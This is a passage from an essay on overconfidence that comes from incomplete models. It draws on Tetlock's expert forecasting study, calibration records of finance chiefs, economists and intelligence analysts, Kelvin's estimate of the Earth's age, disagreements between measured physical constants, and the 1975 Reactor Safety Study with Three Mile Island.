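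It also matters why the concept worked in the old cases and whether the same conditions hold in the new one. Past success isn't enough to show this, because people often reach the right conclusion for the wrong reason. In one study that Wu and Dunning cite, 36 students explained their answers to biology questions. Among those who did not know the concept behind a question, 37% got the answer right anyway, without guessing blindly. Similarly, doctors in the 1840s thought that foul-smelling air caused cholera and plague, so they recommended cleanliness. This was good advice, but the same theory held that the smell of beef caused obesity. Someone who knew which part of the cleaning prevented disease would have had no reason to blame obesity on a smell.

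Finally, someone can compare the concept with the best explanation from experts in the new domain, and count every attempt to use it. The economist should list every firm where he blamed incentives, including those where the new bonus scheme changed nothing, and check whether he was right more often than the managers who blamed something else. If he remembers only the call centre, he will overestimate how often his concept works.

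A theory may rule out some answers without being able to pick the right one. Yudkowsky has written admiringly of how Einstein reached general relativity by reasoning from principles, with little data. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that Einstein spent more than a year pursuing a wrong approach, and that he returned to the right one partly because his calculations did not match the orbit of Mercury.

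## The forecasting records of professionals

Few experts keep count of how often a favourite concept has failed them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked the forecasts of nearly 300 experts over about twenty years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

### Tetlock's experts

In an essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe the sample as economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists whose work involved some forecasting. The participants were anonymous, and according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock asked them about subjects inside and outside their own fields.

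A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as inflation rising, falling or staying the same. The expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, and Tetlock waited to see what happened. Gardner and Tetlock put the total at about 28,000 predictions, while WNYC gives more than 82,000. The larger figure probably includes each of the three ratings as a separate prediction.

Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination (also called resolution). The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same, while formal statistical models did better than every expert.

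An expert who knows a good deal can still score worse than the chimpanzee if she is overconfident. Suppose she always puts 90% on her favourite outcome and 5% on each of the other two, and her favourite happens 55% of the time, compared with 33% for a guess. If we score each question by adding up the squared errors for the three outcomes, so that lower is better, she averages 0.78, while a chimpanzee that puts a third on each gets 0.67. She would have beaten it with a score of 0.60 if she had put 55% on her favourite and split the rest evenly.

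Experts' qualifications, political ideology and access to classified information made little difference to how well they forecast. Overall, they also did little better on questions in their own field. The review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* remarks that knowing a subject raised experts' confidence more than their accuracy. Fame seems to have increased overconfidence. Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues.

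### Hedgehogs and foxes

The experts' style of thinking did make a difference. Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs from foxes, names he took from an essay in which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin quoted a Greek poet's line that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs used one analytical tool in many domains and were far more likely to call an outcome certain or impossible. When they explained their forecasts, they tended to give reasons on one side and to use "moreover" more than "however". Foxes drew on many tools and sources, changed direction more often as they reasoned, and were less sure of themselves.

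Hedgehogs, the experts who relied on one big idea, did clearly worse than random guessing. Foxes, who drew on many ideas, did slightly better than random guessing and sometimes slightly better than a rule that predicted more of the same. They were better than hedgehogs at both calibration and discrimination. They also made fewer extreme predictions, and *Philip Tetlock's Long Now Talk* reports that those were better calibrated than the hedgehogs'.

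Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts. The Long Now Foundation (2007), summarising the same talk, reports that they did worse even than amateurs who followed the news. According to Validea's *Forecasters are Usually Wrong, But Foxes Are Better At It*, they did especially badly on long-range questions within their own specialties, and got worse as they gained experience.

Tetlock's study is the closest thing to a field test of the claim that people apply a favoured concept too widely. He compared people who did this habitually, the "hedgehogs", with people who did it less, using forecasts of real events made before anyone knew the outcomes. If hedgehogs had been overconfident only because they lacked facts, they should have done best in the fields they had studied for years. They did poorly there, which suggests that they lacked competing explanations and used each new fact to support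 the explanation they already had. Something similar may have happened to Oskamp's judges, who grew more confident about a patient with each instalment of his case history.

The effect of long time spans also makes sense. Suppose a political scientist who thinks that ethnic rivalry breaks up states is forecasting whether a country she has studied all her life will break up within ten years. Her theory gives a break-up a 60% chance, but a lot that the theory omits can happen in ten years, so the theory may have only a 30% chance of applying. If about 2% of comparable countries break up in a decade, her fallback probability is 2%, and her confidence should be 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 2%, or about 19%. A hedgehog would give a figure closer to 60%. LeCompte notes in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, that hedgehogs predicted too much change, as one would expect of people who trust a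 theory about the causes of events and neglect how often those events happen.

The evidence is limited because nobody can assign people at random to be hedgehogs. Tetlock sorted the experts by how they described and displayed their own thinking, and being comfortable with uncertainty is part of what makes someone a fox. Some of the link between being a hedgehog and being overconfident is therefore true by definition. The definition doesn't explain the difference in discrimination, though, because being unsure doesn't help anyone tell likely events from unlikely ones.

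### Objections to the study

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2007), thought Tetlock's book might be the best ever written on political psychology but complained that its questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". Tetlock had deliberately left out questions with obvious answers, which experts would have got right. The questions were also easier for the chimps, which stand for random guessing, because somebody who understood the subject had already narrowed the future to three sensible outcomes.

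Caplan's objection is a good reason not to conclude that experts know nothing. It is a weaker defence of their confidence, since an expert with a hard question can always give a less confident probability, such as 40%. Hard questions can also make people look more overconfident than they are, as the laboratory studies showed. The objection doesn't explain why foxes did better than hedgehogs, unless hedgehogs somehow got harder questions.

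A second objection is that many experts know what would follow *if* something happened. An economist may be right that a rent cap would reduce the number of flats to let, without knowing whether the city council will vote for one. In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Gardner and Tetlock concede that the study failed to capture this ability. Some hedgehogs may therefore have had a better theory than their scores suggest, though they were still too sure about which events would happen.

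In the same exchange, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita warned against treating the fox and hedgehog styles as mutually exclusive and argued that a mixture would forecast best. The success of the statistical models partly supports him. A formal model of inflation leaves out nearly everything a specialist knows about a country, yet such models beat the foxes, so simplicity alone can't have been the hedgehogs' problem. A statistician estimates each factor's weight from past data and then applies the same weights every time, whereas a hedgehog can decide case by case how the big idea applies. Gardner and Tetlock add that even sophisticated models tend to work well for a time and then fail, and mention Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that relied on such models and collapsed in 1998.

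In *Blind Empiricism*, Yudkowsky (2017) accepts Tetlock's finding but thinks many people have drawn the wrong lesson from it. Some people he talked to seemed to believe that having any theory at all made them bad hedgehogs. One of them, a start-up founder, wanted to show users a primitive version of his product as soon as possible to see whether they wanted it. Yudkowsky predicted that they wouldn't, because it was not yet the best tool for anything they needed to do. Another founder estimated his company's prospects from the average firm in a neighbouring industry, although his customers had quite different uses for his product.

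Yudkowsky argues that people learn more from an experiment if they use a theory to predict the result beforehand, because the result can then show that the theory is wrong. He agrees that past averages are the best guide to some things. In one study, students expected to finish their assignments ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which they admitted was usual for them. But when a new case has different causes, people can argue endlessly about which past cases resemble it, and they have to think about the causes.

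He concedes that this advice suits only people who can drop a theory as soon as a prediction fails, and that most people can't. They might be safer without big theories. He also warns that his accounts of the conversations are unfair to the other side. One reader, Sarah Constantin, defended the founders, arguing that they may have had good reason to distrust a plausible chain of reasoning about their market. She also pointed out that nobody can choose what to test without some theory.

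Tetlock's foxes had plenty of theories, so his results don't support doing without them. But the results do give anyone with one big theory a good reason to build a record of advance predictions before relying on it. Yudkowsky also recommends making such predictions.

### Finance chiefs

Political experts' poor calibration might reflect a lack of practice, since they seldom have to put numbers on their forecasts, but finance executives work with numbers all day. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey used ten years of quarterly surveys in which American executives, mostly chief financial officers, predicted the return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year. Each executive gave a low figure that they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.

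These ranges should have contained the actual return 80% of the time, but over 13,346 forecasts they did so only 36% of the time. Even in the calmest quarters, the figure was only 59%.

Executives who answered in the same quarter were all predicting the same number, so the 13,346 forecasts depend on only about 40 outcomes, and the 2008 financial crisis fell in the middle of the period. Bad luck could explain part of why so few of the 80% ranges contained the result. But the ranges were also narrow compared with past returns. They averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of past one-year returns covered 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of executives gave a range that wide. If returns follow a bell curve, an 80% range about a third of its proper width would contain the result 34% of the time, which is close to the actual share.

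Ben-David and colleagues found that executives who were overprecise about the stock market also tended to be overprecise about their own firms' projects, and that their firms invested more and borrowed more. They could not establish that overprecision caused the higher investment and borrowing. The sample may be unusual, because 5 to 8% of the executives they contacted replied. However, a later study of Japanese chief executives found similar results.

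Someone with no theory of share prices could have looked up past returns and given a range 42 points wide, so an incomplete understanding of the market does not excuse the executives' narrow ranges. They apparently thought about where the market was heading and not about how far it usually moves in a year.

### Economists

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists at banks and other firms to assign probabilities to a set of ranges, such as growth of 1 to 2% or 2 to 3%. Campbell and Moore (2024), in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, analysed 16,559 of these forecasts, going back to 1968. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports that the economists were on average 53% confident of the range they favoured but were right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right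 two-thirds of the time.

Some economists guessed too high and others too low, so the problem was overprecision rather than optimism. More experienced forecasters were both more accurate and more confident, so they were just as overconfident as the others.

Another analysis of the same survey suggests that this depends on how far ahead the economists forecast. Marco Del Negro's *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024) compares the squared errors of forecasts from 1982 to 2022 with the variance implied by the forecasters' own probabilities. The ratio should be 1 if forecasters judge their uncertainty correctly. For forecasts one to two years ahead it was between two and four, so typical errors were 1.4 to 2 times as large as the economists expected. If the errors followed a bell curve, the economists' 90% ranges would have contained the truth only 59 to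 76% of the time. For forecasts less than a year ahead the ratio was below 1, so typical errors were smaller than the economists expected.

Del Negro's estimates for the longer forecasts are imprecise, and for inflation they are compatible with no overconfidence. They also depend on the method for turning a handful of probabilities into a smooth curve. The evidence of overconfidence is firmer for forecasts of growth more than six quarters ahead.

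### National security officials

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials attending four defence colleges. The participants came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Most questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When participants gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

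The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 anyone can get by answering "50%" to every question. Two-thirds of them scored worse than 0.250. They had some relevant knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled its value. Ninety-six per cent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain of every answer.

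Friedman also gave some officials a statement and others its reverse. For example, half might estimate the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and half the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average estimates should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. The strict form of support theory predicts 100% for such a pair, so it can't explain the excess. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with whatever statement they are given.

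If the first suggestion is right, officials who judge a single hypothesis miss much of the case against it. Friedman gives the example of the aluminium tubes that Iraq was importing in 2002. American analysts concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, but they were for conventional rockets. He thinks the analysts might have done better if they had estimated the chances of centrifuges, rockets and other uses side by side.

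The officials answered quickly, in a survey, and would have taken more care over a real decision. The questions were also not a random sample of the facts that officials need to know, so some of the gap may come from the choice of questions. But the officials were even more overconfident when they forecast future events.

Overconfidence can be much larger when forecasters have a stake in the result. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports that researchers gave their own trials an average 72% chance of finishing on time, but only 13% did. Much of this overconfidence probably comes from hope or a wish to sound committed, so it is weak evidence about incomplete models.

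### Forecasters with good records

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reviewed their record in *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). Experienced bridge players are also well calibrated about whether they will make their contracts.

Gardner and Tetlock credit the weather forecasters' habits of making explicit predictions and revising them in response to clear, prompt feedback. The forecasters also know that their accuracy still declines after a few days.

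Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government intelligence analysts covering the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. Internal versions of the analysts' reports gave each forecast a probability. One forecast gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Outside experts later checked the forecasts against what had happened.

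The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, and their forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study. The analysts were underconfident by about 8 percentage points on average. Events they gave a 90% chance nearly always happened, and Mandel and Barnes found that rounding such forecasts up to certainty improved the analysts' calibration.

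The analysts may have had easier questions than Tetlock's experts. Tetlock set the questions for his experts, whereas an analyst writing a report can choose which events to predict, and it is easy to predict that many countries won't soon start a war. Mandel and Barnes doubt that this explains the underconfidence, because it was greater on harder forecasts. In the laboratory, harder questions usually reduce underconfidence. Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found similar results in another 2,013 forecasts, and again no sign that easy topics explained them. But neither study settles the matter, because neither gave the analysts and Tetlock's experts the same questions.

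Other intelligence records are mixed. Friedman describes one study of 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation, which were overconfident at first but improved over the years, and another of 99 forecasts, which were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. He advises officials to treat a 90% judgement as closer to 60%. That adjustment would have made the Canadian analysts' forecasts much less accurate. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that blanket warnings about overconfidence may just make analysts underconfident.

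### Fuller models or quicker feedback

Weather forecasters have good models of the atmosphere and find out within a day or so whether it rained, so their record can't show whether the good models or the quick feedback keeps them calibrated. The records of the other groups help a little in separating the two.

| Forecasters | When they learn the outcome | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | Within days | Good |
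| Canadian analysts | Mostly within a year, without systematic scoring | Good, somewhat underconfident |
| Economists, less than a year ahead | Within a year | Somewhat underconfident |
| Economists, one to two years ahead | After one to two years | Overconfident, especially about growth |
| Finance chiefs | After a year | Very overconfident |
| Tetlock's hedgehogs, long-range forecasts | After years | Very overconfident |

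Feedback can improve calibration even if people never discover what their models omit. Someone who learns that only 70% of her "90%" forecasts come true can start saying 70% without knowing why the others failed. But she needs a lot of results. A weather forecaster can collect five in a week, while a finance chief needs five years. Even if his 80% ranges were perfect, he would have about a 6% chance of missing three or more times in those five years, so a run like that might not convince him that anything was wrong.

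Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, followed individual chief financial officers over 12 years and found that they widened their forecast ranges after a miss. But they had been so confident at first that they widened them too little and remained overprecise.

The best evidence that models matter too comes from the economists, who were overconfident about the following year but slightly underconfident about the current one. They get one annual figure to check either forecast against, though it arrives later for the longer forecasts. The two forecasts differ more in how much they rely on a model. By the autumn, the government has published much of the data that will determine growth for the year, whereas a forecast for the following year depends much more on the economist's idea of how the economy works. Del Negro cites earlier research which found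 that forecasters disagree more about the distant future, apparently because they have different models as well as different information.

Tetlock's specialists were no better calibrated in their own fields, so knowing more about a subject isn't enough. The Canadian analysts did well even though nobody systematically scored their forecasts. Mandel and Barnes suggest that this was because the analysts had to defend each forecast to managers and to sceptical readers in government, while Tetlock's experts were anonymous. Managers and colleagues also reviewed the drafts, and could have given the analysts a fuller model by pointing out possibilities they had missed. But if the review had only filled gaps, the analysts should have been well calibrated. They were too cautious, most of all on the subjects that mattered most to ministers, so fear of being wrong in public probably also affected their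 forecasts.

Forecasting tournaments combine several of these influences. In the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, thousands of volunteers predicted political events for several years and received scores. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found that the volunteers' confidence roughly matched their accuracy, although Friedman notes that events they called 95% likely happened only about 85% of the time. Unlike Tetlock's earlier experts, the volunteers had an incentive to be accurate, and some had training in probability. Nobody has yet improved a group of professionals' models without changing their feedback, or the reverse, so we can't tell from the records how much each contributes.

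### Forecasts of AI progress

Ngo and others apply the argument about incomplete models to AI, where many forecasters have underestimated progress, even "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Their models evidently lacked something, but knowing this in advance would not have told them whether to raise or lower their estimates. Such errors also do not show that the forecasters were overprecise. Suppose two people each predict that AI systems will score 30% on a difficult mathematics test by the end of the year, and the systems score 90%. If one gave a 90% range of 10 to 95% and the other gave a 90% range of 25 to 40%, only the first allowed for the actual result.

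## Case histories from physics, geology and nuclear engineering

Scientists and engineers often calculate their range of error instead of estimating it by judgment. The calculated range covers uncertainties within the model, such as scatter in the readings or doubt about an input. It can't account for a cause missing from the model, so it can be far too narrow even when the arithmetic is correct.

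### Kelvin's cooling Earth

Rock gets hotter with depth. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used this to date the Earth in *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862). He assumed that the planet began as molten rock, solidified, and has since lost its heat by conduction alone. Soon after it solidified, only a thin outer layer would have been cool, and the temperature would have risen steeply beneath the surface. As the cool layer thickened, the rise became gentler. A gentle rise today therefore means an old Earth:

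age = *T*² ÷ (π·*κ*·*g*²)

Here *T* is the starting temperature, *g* is the present rise in temperature per foot of depth, and *κ* measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. Kelvin took 7,000°F (about 3,900°C) for *T*, 1°F per 50 feet for *g*, and, from observations near Edinburgh, 400 square feet a year for *κ*. These figures give about 98 million years.

Kelvin knew that his inputs were rough. Measured gradients ranged from one degree per 110 feet to one per 15, and because the calculated age is inversely proportional to the square of the gradient, those extremes alone would give ages from 9 to 470 million years. He also admitted that physicists were "very ignorant" of how rock behaves at high temperatures. So he set wide limits and concluded that the Earth had probably solidified between 20 and 400 million years ago.

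Over the next 35 years Kelvin narrowed the range. In *The Age of the Earth as an Abode Fitted for Life* (1897), he put the age between 20 and 40 million years, "probably much nearer 20", mainly because furnace experiments had shown that a typical basalt melted at about 1,200°C. In 1862 he had assumed a much higher melting point because he was anxious not to underestimate the age. Correcting it would by itself have cut his estimate from 100 million years to less than 10 million, but allowing for the effect of pressure on the melting point raised it to about 24 million.

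Geologists felt pressured by physicists' shrinking estimates of the Earth's age. *Geological Time*, an 1895 newspaper article, quotes Archibald Geikie comparing the physicists to King Lear's daughters, who kept reducing their father's allowance.

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, which is 11 times Kelvin's upper limit of 1862 and more than 100 times his upper limit of 1897. Better measurements had made his estimate more precise but less accurate, much as extra tosses made Ruth more confident in a false belief about her coin.

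Other lines of evidence seemed to confirm the result. Kelvin calculated that the Sun had probably not shone for more than 100 million years, since the only plausible source of its energy seemed to be the gravitational collapse that formed it. Some geologists reached similar figures from the thickness of sediments. John Phillips estimated in 1860 that life had existed for 38 to 96 million years, and William Sollas thought in 1895 that the Cambrian period had begun less than 17 million years ago (the modern figure is about 540 million). These arguments were independent, but each had a flaw that made its estimate too low. Nobody could then have found the flaw in the argument about the Sun, because nobody knew of nuclear fusion.

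### Perry's objection

John Perry, an engineer and former assistant to Kelvin, found the main fault in Kelvin's argument about the age of the Earth. He raised it privately in 1894 and published it in *Nature* in 1895. According to *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter, *American Scientist*, 2007), Perry wrote that it was hopeless to expect an error in Kelvin's calculations. He examined the assumptions instead.

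Perry asked what would happen if heat moved much more easily deep inside the Earth than near the surface. His most important suggestion was convection, in which hot material rises and cooler material sinks. If convection continues, the cool outer layer stops thickening, and heat from the whole planet can keep the temperature gradient near the surface steep.

Suppose a solid lid 50 kilometres thick covers a well-stirred interior that starts at Kelvin's 3,900°C. The temperature in the lid at first rises by 78°C per kilometre of depth. This gradient falls to the 36°C per kilometre that Kelvin used when the interior has cooled to 1,800°C. That cooling takes about 2.2 billion years, using Kelvin's figure for how fast heat spreads through rock and assuming the same heat capacity throughout. Perry's model likewise allowed any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

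Kelvin ruled out a liquid interior because his work on tides had shown that much of the Earth is as rigid as steel. Perry answered that rock might be rigid for hours and still flow over a billion years, and he compared it to cobbler's wax. He chose this comparison because Kelvin himself liked to demonstrate that corks would float up and bullets would sink through a layer of the wax over a year, even though it was solid to the touch.

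Kelvin knew about convection from his own lecture room but had not connected it with the mantle, even when Perry, his former assistant, prompted him. His reply, *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth* (1895), did not discuss convection. Instead, he disputed Perry's suggestion that hot rock conducts heat better than cold rock, citing new measurements in which the conductivity of basalt and marble hardly changed with temperature and that of rock salt and quartz fell. Kelvin's argument about conductivity was the stronger one. He also objected that Perry's mathematics treated a gradual change as a sudden one, and Perry supplied a more general solution in *On the Age of the Earth* (1895).

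The episode is an imperfect example of simple neglect. Until 1894 Kelvin may have overlooked the possibility that the Earth's interior flows. After that he knew of it and either misunderstood it or set it aside, which fits the older explanation, overconfidence, at least as well.

### Why radioactivity was not the answer

In the usual account, radioactivity refuted Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found in 1903 that radioactive decay gives off heat. The next year, with Kelvin in the audience, Ernest Rutherford said that Kelvin had limited the age of the Earth provided nobody discovered a new source of heat.

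Including radioactive heat would hardly have changed Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, even though radioactivity supplies about half of the heat now leaving the Earth. England and colleagues point out in American Scientist that most of this heat arises deep in the mantle, which is 2,900 kilometres thick. In Kelvin's model, conduction could draw on only the outer 100 kilometres or so in 100 million years. That layer is about 5% of the mantle's volume, so if the sources were evenly spread, it would produce about a fortieth of the present heat flow. A more careful calculation, using the real distribution of radioactive rock, leads to the same conclusion. Correcting Kelvin's inputs would not have fixed his estimate either, since modern values still give 24 to 96 million years.

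In *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, Stevenson (2010) argues that an Earth with no radioactivity would very likely still convect. He adds that Kelvin could have got roughly the right age by dividing the planet's total heat by the rate at which it loses heat, which gives around 10 billion years. Kelvin's figure of tens of millions of years is a fair estimate of the typical age of the ocean floor, where hot rock has come to the surface and cooled.

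Anyone who checked Kelvin's assumptions could have found the real flaw, whereas finding a flaw due to radioactivity would have required a discovery from a branch of physics that did not yet exist. A modest allowance for the real flaw would also have changed his conclusions. Suppose he had thought that his model had a 90% chance of applying, and that if it did not, the geologists had an even chance of being right that the Earth was more than 400 million years old. He should then have given such an age a probability of at least 5%, but his 1897 range left it practically none.

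### The record of measured constants

One famous mistake could be a fluke, but physicists have measured some quantities many times and stated a margin of error each time, so we can check how often later values fell outside the earlier margins.

In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986, reprinted 2002), Henrion and Fischhoff compared past measurements of the fundamental constants with later values and concluded that the stated errors had been consistently too small. In 1912 Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching drops of oil drift through air. Fifteen years later, his value turned out to be wrong by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he had relied on a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. In another case, six measurements of a quantity in particle physics made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but more accurate ones since then have differed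 from their average by about seven standard deviations, and nothing in the experimental procedures explained the change.

The Berkeley physicist Raymond Birge, who compiled recommended values of the physical constants, gave the speed of light as 299,796 kilometres per second in 1929, with an error of 4. In 1941, after several new measurements, he lowered it to 299,776, with the same error, and remarked that the value had at last settled down. The accepted value is now 299,792.458, so his second figure was too low by about 16 kilometres per second, four times the stated error. His first had been much closer. Physicists then usually quoted a "probable error", meaning that the true value had an even chance of lying within it. If errors follow a bell curve, a miss at least four times that size should happen less than once in a hundred attempts.

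The measurements behind the 1941 figure for the speed of light agreed with one another, but this agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Several of them used the same kind of electrical shutter to chop the beam of light, so they could have shared a fault. Experimenters may also stop looking for mistakes once their result matches the accepted one.

In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, the statistician Youden (1961) wrote that two laboratories' results nearly always differ by a large multiple of their stated error, which each laboratory bases on repeated readings under carefully controlled conditions. Repeating a measurement reveals only the scatter in one apparatus, not a fault that affects every reading equally.

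Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, checked a far larger set, about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from physics, medicine and comparisons between laboratories. He took every pair of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference by the combined error:

*z* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| ÷ √(*u*₁² + *u*₂²)

If one laboratory reports 100 ± 3 and another 112 ± 4, the combined error is 5 and the results differ by 2.4 combined errors (*z* = 2.4). If the stated errors were right and followed a bell curve, only about one pair in 1.7 million would differ by more than five combined errors.

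| Measurements | Differ by more than 1 combined error | More than 2 | More than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected on a bell curve | 32% | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Nuclear physics | 38% | 16% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 41% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Medicine | 47% | 18% | 2.0% |
| Seven physical constants | 42% | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 58% | 35% | 12% |

In nuclear physics, small disagreements between measurements are only slightly more common than the stated errors predict, while very large ones are tens of thousands of times too common. This pattern suggests that the stated error is usually about right but that experimenters have sometimes missed something important. Uniformly understated errors would not produce it. Suppose the stated errors are right for nine pairs of measurements in ten, and the real errors are five times as large for the tenth. Then 37% of pairs would differ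 by more than one combined error and 3.2% by more than five, close to the nuclear figures. But only 11% would differ by more than two, compared with the actual 16%, so the real mixture must be more varied.

Physicists have sometimes discovered an effect they had overlooked. During the first five years of the LEP collider near Geneva, nobody running it considered that local trains might affect measurements of a particle's mass. Better monitoring then revealed odd variations in the magnetic field, which investigators traced to electric current leaking from the railway and flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe.

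The most telling comparison in Bailey's data is between two kinds of measurement made by the same six leading national laboratories. When they measured physical standards such as length and mass, their disagreements came close to a bell curve. When they measured things like the mercury in salmon or the chromium in steel, extreme disagreements were about as common as among laboratories in general. The staff may have differed, but a culture of carelessness or bravado would presumably have affected both kinds of work. A more likely reason is that metrologists understand nearly everything that can disturb a length measurement, while chemists understand less of what can disturb a measurement of mercury in fish. Laboratories have also shared methods for measuring physical standards for longer, which could make their results agree without being right.

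Results can disagree widely without anyone having misjudged the uncertainty. The largest disagreement in the medical data was over fever after two types of whooping cough vaccine. The trials were partly measuring different things, because they had studied different populations and defined fever and other minor reactions differently.

A published margin of error is also not the same as a physicist's confidence in the result. In *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, Grégis (2018) describes a dilemma for those who recommend values of the physical constants, because a wide margin is safer but a narrow one is more informative. In *Uncertainty*, Beauchemin and Staley (2026) use measurements of the speed of light to argue that inquiring into uncertainty is worthwhile even when it does not yield a number. Particle physicists wait for a result five standard deviations from what known physics predicts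 before they announce a discovery, because they have seen too many weaker results disappear. This rule suggests that they do not take stated errors at face value. The record therefore shows that calculated errors leave things out, but it is weaker evidence that the physicists who published them thought they were complete.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers in the 1970s could not check their estimates of the probability of a meltdown against a long record, because no large American power station had suffered one. The Reactor Safety Study, directed by Norman Rasmussen of MIT and published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, calculated the probability from the failure rates of parts.

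The method uses fault trees, the diagrams that psychologists pruned in the experiment with the car that would not start. If any one of several rare faults can cause a failure, the probability of failure is roughly the sum of their probabilities. If several faults must occur together, the engineer multiplies their probabilities. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. Either of two emergency pumps can then cool the core, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, and the core melts once in 10 million years.

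If a mistake in the maintenance manual disables both pumps at once, one time in 1,000, the pumps fail together about 11 times as often as before, and the core melts about once in 900,000 years. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and more data on how often single pumps fail would not reveal it. A real example occurred at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, a few months before the final report. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the insulation around some cables, and the fire disabled many of one reactor's emergency cooling systems.

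The study estimated the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. Its summary compared the danger to the public with that from falling meteorites.

The commission then asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In 1978 the panel praised the method as a real advance on earlier approaches to reactor safety, but could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. The study had left out operators' ability to improvise in an accident, which tended to make its estimate too high, but it had also dealt inadequately with common-cause failures and might have missed some kinds of accident. The panel was certain, however, that the stated margins of error were too narrow. It also said that nobody can make a fault tree complete in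 a mathematical sense, and that analysts should aim to show that whatever they left out contributes little to the risk. In January 1979 the commission accepted these findings, withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall estimate of risk reliable.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened ten weeks later. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Other instruments suggested that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, which had started automatically and was working. About half of the core melted.

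Critics and defenders of the study could both cite the accident. The study had warned that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that then worried regulators, and a stuck valve amounts to a small leak. But the analysts had mostly treated people as components that might fail to act, and their trees largely left out the possibility that a crew would misunderstand the situation and switch off a safety system for what seemed good reasons.

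A single accident is weak but useful evidence about a small probability. American power reactors had by then run for roughly 450 reactor-years. If the rate was one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time was about 2%. At one per 4,000, the pessimistic end of the study's margin, the chance was about 11%. A later analysis for the commission used near-accidents from 1969 to 1979, which are more numerous than accidents, and estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. Even the low end of that range is 34 times the study's figure, though industry reviewers thought the estimate was much too high.

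### How regulators came to handle completeness

After Three Mile Island, engineers used fault trees more, since the method had at least pointed towards the right kind of accident. They also began to treat omissions from the analyses as a separate problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1983 guide to the method discussed uncertainty about numbers, about models and about completeness. The commission's 1998 rules for using such analyses in decisions adopted the same three headings.

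Its later guidance further divides completeness uncertainty by whether the analysts know what is missing. Suppose a company wants to test an emergency pump less often, but its analysis omits fires. The company can add fires to the model, use a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that they would not change the answer, or narrow its request so that fires do not matter.

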